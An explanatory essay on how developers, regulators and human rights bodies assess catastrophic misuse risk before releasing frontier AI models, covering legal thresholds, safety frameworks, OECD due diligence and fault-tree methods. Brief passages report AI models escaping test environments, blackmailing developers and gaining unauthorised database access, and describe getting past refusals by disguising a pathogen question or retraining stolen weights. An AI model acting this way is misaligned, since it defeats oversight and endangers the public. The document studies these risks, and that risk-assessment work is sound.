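# Assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse before a frontier AI model is released

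## What is catastrophic misuse, and what must be decided before a model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model that helps a student fix a program or a laboratory plan an experiment can also help someone hurt people, and after release its developer no longer chooses who uses it or why. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to kill or injure a great many people, or to do damage on a comparable scale. Before releasing a model, its developer has to judge how likely such misuse is, what would prevent it, and whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

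### The basic terms

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can lose the label without changing. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a criterion that is easier to measure. It defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that better algorithms can yield a more capable and riskier model below that threshold. It also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell outside the definition, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their refusals than similar American models. From January 2027, California's Department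 of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. If a model tells a nurse the wrong dose, that is an accident, and if it escapes its developer's control and does damage nobody asked for, it is acting on its own. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, with cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use" and both unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions". The distinction is less clear for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without supervision. Someone who gives an agent a malicious goal has still misused it, even if the agent takes every step itself. The EU legal term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader, because it includes innocent uses that the provider did not intend.

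A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine or a model able to coach a beginner through work with a dangerous pathogen. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what is available without it. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

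Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose that without the model there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. Suppose also that releasing the model without safeguards would raise the chance to 3 in 1,000. Expected deaths would rise to thirty a year, twenty of them due to the model's uplift. Safeguards that stopped three-quarters of the additional attacks would cut those twenty to five, which is the model's residual risk. Nobody has real numbers of this quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, observes that nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts.

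### How large is a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses at least 10,000 deaths or at least $100 billion in costs to society, a threshold it calls "somewhat arbitrary". California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, which a single incident meets if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion.

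Other American states have adopted California's numbers. New York's original 2025 law referred to "critical harm" to 100 or more people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this with California's threshold, and the new wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as virtually identical.

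| Where the definition comes from | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | 10,000 or more deaths | $100 billion or more |
| UK National Risk Register, cited by the Frontier Model Forum | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| New York's original law, described by Cooley | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
| California, Illinois and New York as amended | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |
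| "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | No figure | No figure |

The threshold chosen affects which attacks an assessor has to consider. A chemical release in one crowded station could meet California's threshold, but killing 10,000 people would usually take something closer to an epidemic.

Besides its numerical thresholds, the Californian test requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, and that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Because of the oversight condition, the cyberattack clause would not cover a criminal gang directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, though most people would call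 that catastrophic misuse. Companies' own policies are usually wider here. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such policies by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists help to human cyberattackers among the most common concerns.

European legislators took another route. A "systemic risk" under the AI Act is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread at scale. Amendments to the Act have left that definition unchanged. It is very broad: the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* gives examples running from major accidents to the spread of false or discriminatory content. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act narrows it somewhat.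 According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, namely CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and then look for others. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for something else again, the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy.)

### The order of the decision

Most large developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Alaga and colleagues find that these frameworks usually have four parts: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governing the company so that it follows the policy. For misuse, this work consists of answering five questions, each of which depends on the previous answer.

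**Which harms are possible?** Assessors write threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want, what they can already do and which steps they must complete. They can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from what the model can do and ask how someone might abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. It also suggests that a framework should include a harm only if the model adds to the danger, the harm is severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it is liable to happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. An improbable attack can still qualify if the path to it is credible and enough people would die.

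**How much does the model add?** Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. When METR compared the frameworks, one threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. OpenAI's equivalent was the ability to give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

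That date matters because if every developer compares its new model with those already on the market, each can truthfully report a small increase in danger while the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but a cautious company may then have to hold back a model when a competitor already sells one just as dangerous. The Forum treats the choice between these baselines as unresolved. SB 53 settles a small part of it. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore use this exclusion for information found in a textbook, but not for information available only from a rival's chatbot.

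Developers can guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, or limiting access to certain customers. They also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters and account checks. METR found measures against misuse in all twelve policies it examined and protection of weights in eleven.

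**What risk remains?** The UK government's list of practices asks companies to commit in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold, and then to reassess, because those mitigations may prove too weak. A second kind of threshold then applies to the risk that remains. It is usually a phrase, such as OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, or Amazon's of whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence meets either standard. Alaga and colleagues note that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, so each developer sets its own. This is probably the weakest point in the sequence, because the company that profits from the release also decides how much danger everyone else should bear. The UK government's document recognises this difficulty and suggests that companies consult governments and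 other outsiders when they set thresholds.

**Should the developer release, restrict or withhold the model?** A company can offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut people off, or admit only vetted users. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. A model that is tolerable in one setting may be intolerable in another, so it makes sense that Meta's framework assesses risk separately for closed, limited and open release. Withholding a model from the public does not remove all the danger, because someone may steal it or misuse it inside the company. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe how they review risks before extensive internal use as well as before release.

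In practice, the evidence may not settle even the second question. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The companies could not show that the models were safe enough to release without these safeguards, though they had not shown that the models were dangerous either.

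### How the practice developed

The idea of withholding a language model because people might misuse it became widely known in February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version, citing the risk of large-scale deception through fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, but no one had decided beforehand what evidence would justify each larger release.

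In 2023, AI companies began stating in advance which model abilities would trigger which protections. METR promoted these "if-then" policies, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to identify and manage severe risks, to be accountable for doing so, and to be appropriately open with outsiders about their methods. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies themselves would choose.

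Four more companies joined, but in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found published policies from only twelve companies. Nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. Seven addressed the need to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

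By late 2026 the voluntary practice had become partly compulsory. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley notes that New York's law focuses on transparency and reporting and does not prescribe limits on deployment. California's law takes the same approach, so companies still decide whether to release a model. That could change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by US Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The danger has also become less speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, cites models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws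 and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The frameworks draw most on two older fields, safety engineering and security. Safety engineers trace how a system could cause harm and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. Security specialists assume an intelligent adversary who studies the defences and looks for a way around them. A third practice, human rights due diligence, starts with the people who might be harmed. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights provide its central formula, that companies should "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" their effects on human rights.

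## What would a human rights assessment ask about a dangerous model?

A human rights assessor reviewing a frontier model before release would ask who could be hurt, how badly, whether the harm could be repaired, and what part the developer would have played in it. These questions come from the UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, governments have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including businesses, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Both must help people who are harmed obtain a remedy.

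To respect human rights, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm to people's rights, and should address such harm when it occurs. It should also try to prevent harm by others that is directly linked to its products or services. This responsibility exists whether or not governments meet their own duties, so the lack of a national law on dangerous models does not excuse a developer. A human rights assessor looks for risks to people. Risks to the company, such as a lawsuit or a falling share price, belong in an ordinary corporate risk register.

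### Due diligence step by step

Due diligence is the process a company uses to check that it is meeting this responsibility. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adapted it to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and has six steps, which a company should repeat for as long as it develops and offers a model.

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that might be able to coach someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous pathogen. The company first gets itself ready by adopting policies, giving staff a way to raise concerns, planning for failures and working out how to withdraw a model safely.

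The second step is to identify and assess the possible harms, beginning with a broad survey and then examining the worst in more detail. The OECD includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses among its examples of high-risk uses, and mentions that AI can lower the barriers to designing or acquiring a weapon. The developer should consider any misuse it could reasonably foresee, as well as theft of the model and misuse by insiders before release. It should also consult the people who might be harmed. If it cannot reach them, as with an epidemic whose victims nobody could name in advance, it should consult independent experts and civil society groups instead.

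The third step is to stop any harm already happening and to prevent or reduce the rest. For misuse, the OECD suggests checking customers' identities, limiting how much a user can generate, filtering outputs and prohibiting certain uses. A developer can widen access gradually as evidence comes in. If it doubts that it can make a model safe at the planned size, it can train a smaller one first. It should also consider the drawbacks of its precautions. Identity checks mean collecting more personal information, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may hinder a vaccine researcher.

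If severe harm is imminent or under way, the developer should halt development and deployment until it can manage the risks "sufficiently". That word is open to wide interpretation, and by the time an epidemic looked imminent, it might be impossible to stop. Most frontier safety frameworks are firmer, at least as written, because they tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds that the company sets in advance.

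In the fourth step, the developer checks whether its measures are working and whether it missed anything. In the fifth, it publishes the risks it found, how it ranked them, its test results and how people have tried to get around its safeguards, though it may withhold details for security or commercial reasons. The sixth step is remedy, which a company owes when it has caused or contributed to harm. Remedy aims to return people to the situation they would have been in without the harm, but no payment can do this for someone who has died.

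The OECD argues that its approach fills gaps in other AI frameworks, particularly on consultation and remedy. Its own comparison supports the claim about remedy. It lists provisions from both the EU AI Act and the main American risk management framework, from the standards agency NIST, that match steps two to five, but none from either for step six, which covers remedy.

### Severity and likelihood

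Under Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every possible harm at once should begin with the most severe harms, or with those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and remediability (how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation). A pandemic started with a model's help would be about as severe as possible on all three. A leak of a million people's medical records might match it on scope, but the people affected would survive and could be compensated.

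The OECD departs somewhat from the Guiding Principles by ranking harms by severity and likelihood together, which can change the order. Suppose one risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another is bad medical advice that kills 15 people every year. The attack's expected toll is ten deaths a year, so a ranking by expected deaths puts the medical advice first, while a ranking by severity puts the attack first because it would affect far more people.

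When a developer faces one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk, the OECD does not require it to put either first. The developer should show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It should also be open about its criteria. Two developers with the same evidence could still rank the risks differently.

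I think the severity rule is the better starting point for catastrophic misuse, because multiplying each harm by a guessed probability can make an enormous one look negligible.

But the rule about which harms to tackle first needs a minimum threshold of plausibility, or an assessor could spend all their time on disasters that nobody has a credible way of causing. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should eventually address all its harms. The rule only sets the order in which it does so, and doesn't determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

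Evidence of likelihood is hard to find. The OECD's examples of such evidence are numerous reports of people misusing similar systems, and reports from a fifth of a chatbot's users that it has shared violent content. No such reports exist for a kind of attack that has never happened, so an assessor has to rely on threat models and tests of what the model can do.

### Would the developer share responsibility for an attack?

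A company's obligations depend on how it is involved in the harm. It may cause the harm, contribute to harm that someone else causes, or be directly linked to the harm through a business relationship. The OECD's example of causing harm is a company that trains a model on its users' private data and lets the model leak that data. When a stranger uses a model to plan an attack, the stranger causes the deaths, so the question is whether the developer contributed to them or is directly linked to them.

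A company contributes to a harm if it facilitates it or gives someone an incentive to cause it, and if its part is more than trivial. The OECD illustrates this with a firm that sells software for monitoring employees, including negative remarks they make about their employer. One customer, already reported to have been fined for union busting, uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed, because the product's intended use was likely to do harm, its safeguards were inadequate and the reported fine should have alerted it to the risk. In a second version, a university obtains the software for a productivity study and then uses it to secretly monitor its staff. The seller has not contributed to this harm, since it had no particular reason to expect the abuse.

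A frontier developer looks at first like the seller in the second version. It offers a general-purpose model for ordinary work, and the attacker may have no record at all. But the developer has also tested the model. If those tests showed that it could take a novice most of the way to a biological weapon, then the developer could foresee this kind of abuse without knowing who would attempt it. The amount of uplift matters too. A model that repeats what is in a textbook makes a trivial contribution, while one that corrects an attacker's failed experiments may make a substantial one. The OECD gives no example involving weapons or an anonymous attacker, but its reasoning leads to roughly these results:

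| What happened | Likely involvement | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed substantial uplift, and the developer released the model with weak safeguards | Contribution | End its contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining risk, and help to remedy the harm |
| An account holder defeated strong safeguards in a way nobody had foreseen | Direct link | Use its leverage to prevent further harm |
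| The developer learned of repeated abuse and did nothing | A link that has become a contribution | The same as for contribution |
| A thief copied the weights | Unclear, since a thief has no business relationship with the developer; poor security might count as contribution | At the least, secure the weights beforehand |

The difference between the first two rows matters a great deal to victims. A company that is only linked to a harm should press whoever did it to provide a remedy, but does not have to provide one itself. If a terrorist group did the harm, victims are unlikely to get much from that pressure.

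Leverage is a company's ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. In most industries, using it means talking to a supplier, writing conditions into a contract or threatening to take business elsewhere. The OECD treats ending the relationship as a last resort, but allows it because of the severity of the harm alone. Cutting off a suspected attacker's access at once is plainly better than a plan for gradual improvement, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can do so in seconds. Once a developer has published the weights, it has almost no leverage over the people who download them, so it has to use most of its influence before release.

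### How assessors have applied the method to AI

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers everyone from suppliers of training data to users. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it knows the industry well but is not entirely independent of it. The assessment groups the risks under six headings: equality, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought. A mass-casualty attack would fit most naturally under bodily integrity.

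BSR doubts that a developer can deal with every risk in the underlying model, because the developer does not yet know how other companies will use it. This is persuasive for discrimination in hiring, which depends heavily on what the employer does with the model, but less so for weapons. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in any product, and the original developer can test for that knowledge and train the model to withhold it before anyone else builds on it. The OECD suggests that developers of underlying models may be "control points", meaning companies with so many business relationships that checking these companies covers much of the market.

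BSR also worked with B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, on three papers that became the basis for its assessment. One is a taxonomy of the human rights risks connected to generative AI. A taxonomy can help assessors see which rights are at stake, but they still need other evidence to judge whether a given model would bring an attacker closer to a weapon.

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a three-stage framework for measuring these risks. An evaluator picks tasks that could affect people's rights in a particular setting, designs measures of scale, scope and likelihood, and then interprets the results for each right. The measures leave out remediability, on the grounds that it depends on whoever is using the model and not on the output. The evaluator considers it in the final stage, for example by asking whether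 an editor would catch a mistake.

Raman and colleagues tried this out on political news. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers gave five models articles about the debate from 14 news outlets, with 12 versions of the instructions, and asked for headlines. They rated headlines that repeated the claim without correcting it as the most severe harm to readers' access to information. They used the share of such headlines to measure likelihood, and mentions of Haitians or migrants in them to measure scope.

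Overall, 53.3% of the headlines said explicitly that the claim was false, 28.2% implied it and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick most often (24.8%). But when Claude did not correct the claim, it referred to ethnicity 72.8% of the time, the highest rate of the five models, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. The smaller differences between models may not be reliable, because the keyword method used to sort the headlines agreed with human labels only about 79% of the time.

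An evaluator could use the same stages for dangerous instructions, which Raman and colleagues mention as one kind of undesirable output, but would need a different measure of likelihood. The share of bad answers is a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will see, but not to what an attacker can get by trying repeatedly. If a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it at least once. The headline study also began with a known use in a known profession, whereas a developer releasing a general-purpose model has no such starting point.

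According to BSR, few companies had published full human rights assessments of AI by February 2025, and BSR itself drew on several unpublished ones. Its published example is Microsoft's, which covers the company's cloud and AI business for corporate customers rather than a single frontier model. Outsiders therefore had little chance to see how a leading developer would apply the severity tests to a model that might help with a weapon.

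### Criticisms of the OECD's approach

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had pressed for stronger guidance, was disappointed with the OECD's guidance, mainly because it does not list and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. The network also faults the OECD for saying too little about governments as users, and potential abusers, of AI, and for only hinting at the gaps in rival standards. It still considers the guidance useful for its six steps and its emphasis on consulting people affected by AI.

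The OECD explains that it took a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not go out of date, and that each company should identify the risks that matter in its own circumstances. That is a fair reason not to attempt a complete list, but a weaker one for offering so few worked examples, since the method would still be useful if an example went out of date. Catastrophic misuse gets more attention than most subjects in the guidance, as the OECD lists weapons first among high-risk uses, but none of the scenarios about responsibility deals with weapons.

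The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, objects more fundamentally to calling human rights violations "risks" at all. Linis-Dinco argues in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the term lets a company treat violations as probabilities to manage or accept. The statement also criticizes the OECD for promising that responsible AI brings a competitive advantage, for excluding the hardware supply chain, and for asking companies only to "consider" what they should be obliged to do.

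Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The OECD leaves out mining and hardware manufacture because it has separate guidance on them. Linis-Dinco faults it for ignoring data labellers in countries like the Philippines, but one of the OECD's main scenarios concerns labellers whose work damages their mental health. The objection to the word "risk" has more force, because the OECD uses it for actual harms as well as potential ones. Before release, though, catastrophic misuse of the model has not happened and may never happen, so an assessor can hardly avoid talking about probability. The objection still leaves the question of who gets to accept that probability on behalf of everyone else, and Manushya's answer is binding global legislation.

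### Does the right to life oblige governments to act?

Human rights treaties bind governments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under that right, a government must not take life arbitrarily and must take steps to protect people from other threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.

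Much of the argument concerns how certain a threat has to be before governments must act. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that governments must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a government can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. It has also endorsed the precautionary principle for environmental threats, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be irreversible. Druzin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI. They add that governments can be responsible for harm abroad that begins on their territory, which matters because so few countries host the leading developers.

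Their subject is mainly the loss of control over AI, but misuse may be an easier case. Governments have a familiar duty to protect people from violence by other people, and that duty does not depend on any theory about how a future AI system would behave.

The weakest point is the step from the environment to AI, which is an argument by analogy that no court has yet confirmed.

In a 1998 case about protecting particular people from attack, the European Court of Human Rights required something much more definite, "a real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues would also like to require developers to prove that their products are safe, but they acknowledge that this version of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. Other critics object that the benefits of AI are certain and the catastrophes speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a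 legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate does not specify what the regulation should contain. A government might claim to have met the duty with a law that only requires companies to publish their safety policies.

The argument also does not apply directly to companies. Druzin and colleagues concede that private companies have no legal obligation under international human rights law to guard against such threats, and that the Guiding Principles do not create one. National laws can impose one, and the OECD notes that legislators are increasingly writing this kind of due diligence into law. ReliefWeb reported that the UN's working group on business and human rights has seen a similar move towards binding rules on AI, but found the rules fragmented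 and their exceptions broad.

The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity", and called for agreed red lines and independent verification. Katanich, in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, reported that he also promised to write to AI companies. His examples of models that escape from their testing environments or blackmail their developers are failures of control, not misuse. A spokeswoman, quoted in The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.

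The letter followed a week later. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that it went to governments as well as developers. Türk welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluation and closer cooperation between companies, but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that he asked countries that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make human rights due diligence compulsory.

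These measures would apply to misuse as much as to loss of control. But if legislators copied the OECD's six steps into law unchanged, a developer would still judge for itself when it had managed a danger "sufficiently". That would not meet the objection in Türk's letter, which was to companies deciding on their own how much danger everyone else has to live with.

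## What does safety engineering add, and does it work against deliberate harm?

A human rights assessment can rank harms by severity, but it does little to help a developer estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Safety engineers have spent decades estimating how likely failures are in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. But they developed most of their methods for accidental equipment failures, whereas someone planning a mass killing will try to make the safeguards fail.

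### Finding and ranking hazards

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for what could go wrong. Engineers list each hazard in a table with the events that would trigger it and the harm that would follow, then rate its probability and severity. Managers can then see what to fix first and whether a safeguard has improved a rating.

OpenAI carried out an early analysis of this kind on Codex, a language model that wrote code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) summarised some of the findings, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the method. Engineers usually know roughly what a machine can do before they list its hazards, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more,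 and it could not design a large system such as aircraft software.

The team then looked for hazards in six areas: the model's applications, its alignment with users' intentions, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). "Catastrophic" included any death, "critical" included injuries that might put several people in hospital, "major" meant injury to a few people, and "minor" meant no lasting harm. Khlaaf and colleagues give three sample entries:

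| Hazard | First rating | Proposed safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states or groups build weapons or aerospace systems more easily | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Security scanning, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

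Each rating leads to a decision. A 2B hazard is unacceptable, and operations must stop until someone fixes it, while senior managers may accept or reject a 2C hazard. Both 1E and 3E are acceptable after a management review, so the safeguards against weapons development improved the rating without changing the decision. Biased code ranked as more urgent than weapons because Codex could write little beyond short, tightly specified functions. That ranking was sensible for Codex, but the team warned that the weapons risk could grow as models improved.

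The scale is less useful for catastrophic misuse. Its top category starts at one death, so a fatal software error and an epidemic that killed a million people would get the same severity rating. The "improbable" rating for weapons was also based on what Codex could do, with no estimate of how many people might try to misuse it. Oddly, the safeguards lowered this hazard's severity rating but not its probability rating, even though a limit on usage should make an attack harder to carry out rather than less deadly.

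Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing between safeguards by a long-standing rule that the residual risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule weighs what a safeguard would achieve against what it would cost. British safety law favours safety in this comparison, requiring an operator to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For each possible safeguard, the rule should therefore produce either a decision to adopt it or a recorded reason for leaving it out.

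ALARP requires more of a developer than a single risk threshold does. A company whose model was already below its threshold would still have to add a cheap and effective filter. But to apply the rule, the company needs some estimate of how much risk the filter would remove.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose the disaster is that a model gives a novice usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The novice could defeat both the model's trained refusals and the filter on its outputs, or could obtain a stolen copy of the weights and train the refusals out of it. Engineers join causes with "and" when all of them are necessary and with "or" when any one is enough.

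The tree gives a list of "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster. In this example, either the refusals and the filter both fail, or someone steals the weights and retrains the model. A developer could see from the list that improving the filter would do nothing about stolen weights.

An event tree works forwards from a triggering event, such as an attempted attack, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it holds or fails. Engineers use it to estimate how often each outcome will occur, and they often get the probabilities for its branches from fault trees.

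The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. The model's trained refusals and its output filter each fail 10% of the time. Someone who gets past both has a 2% chance of carrying out the attack, because the laboratory work is still difficult. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

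But a trick that gets past the refusals, such as disguising a question about a pathogen as one about a vaccine, may also get past the filter. Suppose the filter fails in half the cases where the refusals have failed. The result is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years, which is five times the earlier figure.

| Outcome of the ten attempts | Independent safeguards | Filter fails half the time the refusals do |
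|---|---|---|
| Refusals hold | 9 | 9 |
| Refusals fail, filter holds | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both fail, attack fails | 0.098 | 0.49 |
| Both fail, attack succeeds | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Testing each safeguard separately might not reveal the difference, so the developer has to test both against the same attacks. In the second case, the filter could still fail 10% of the time overall if it failed only about 5.6% of the time when the refusals held.

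Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, calls this assumption "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Accounting for all such links quickly becomes laborious, since five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

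The example also shows how ALARP might work with numbers. If the developer could make the filter fail independently of the refusals, that change would prevent 0.008 successful attacks a year. If each attack would have killed 10,000 people, the change would prevent 80 expected deaths a year, and few engineering costs would be grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

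Probabilistic risk assessment combines many such trees into an estimate for a whole system. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale example. It broke a possible reactor disaster down into smaller failures, put a probability on each and combined the probabilities. An operator can use such an assessment to estimate how often to expect accidents of different sizes and which failures contribute most to the total risk.

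Probabilistic risk assessment works best when engineers know how often each part fails. An analyst can look up or model the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and circuit breakers. A language model has no equivalent parts, and its behaviour can change with further training. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

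The framework changes the traditional method in three ways. First, assessors search for hazards by going through a list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. This should turn up dangers that are missing from the usual lists. Second, they trace each path to harm in both directions, forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. Third, they record their assumptions and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, which may each span a factor of ten. A report card then combines the estimates for all the risks assessed.

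Bands that wide would barely separate the two answers in the event tree above. Such uncertain inputs probably don't justify more precision, but a developer could be unable to tell whether a new safeguard had helped.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has attempted more exact estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the expected damage in a year is:

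number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The experts judged how likely each step was to succeed given that the previous one had, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. They also judged how all four factors would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible damage.

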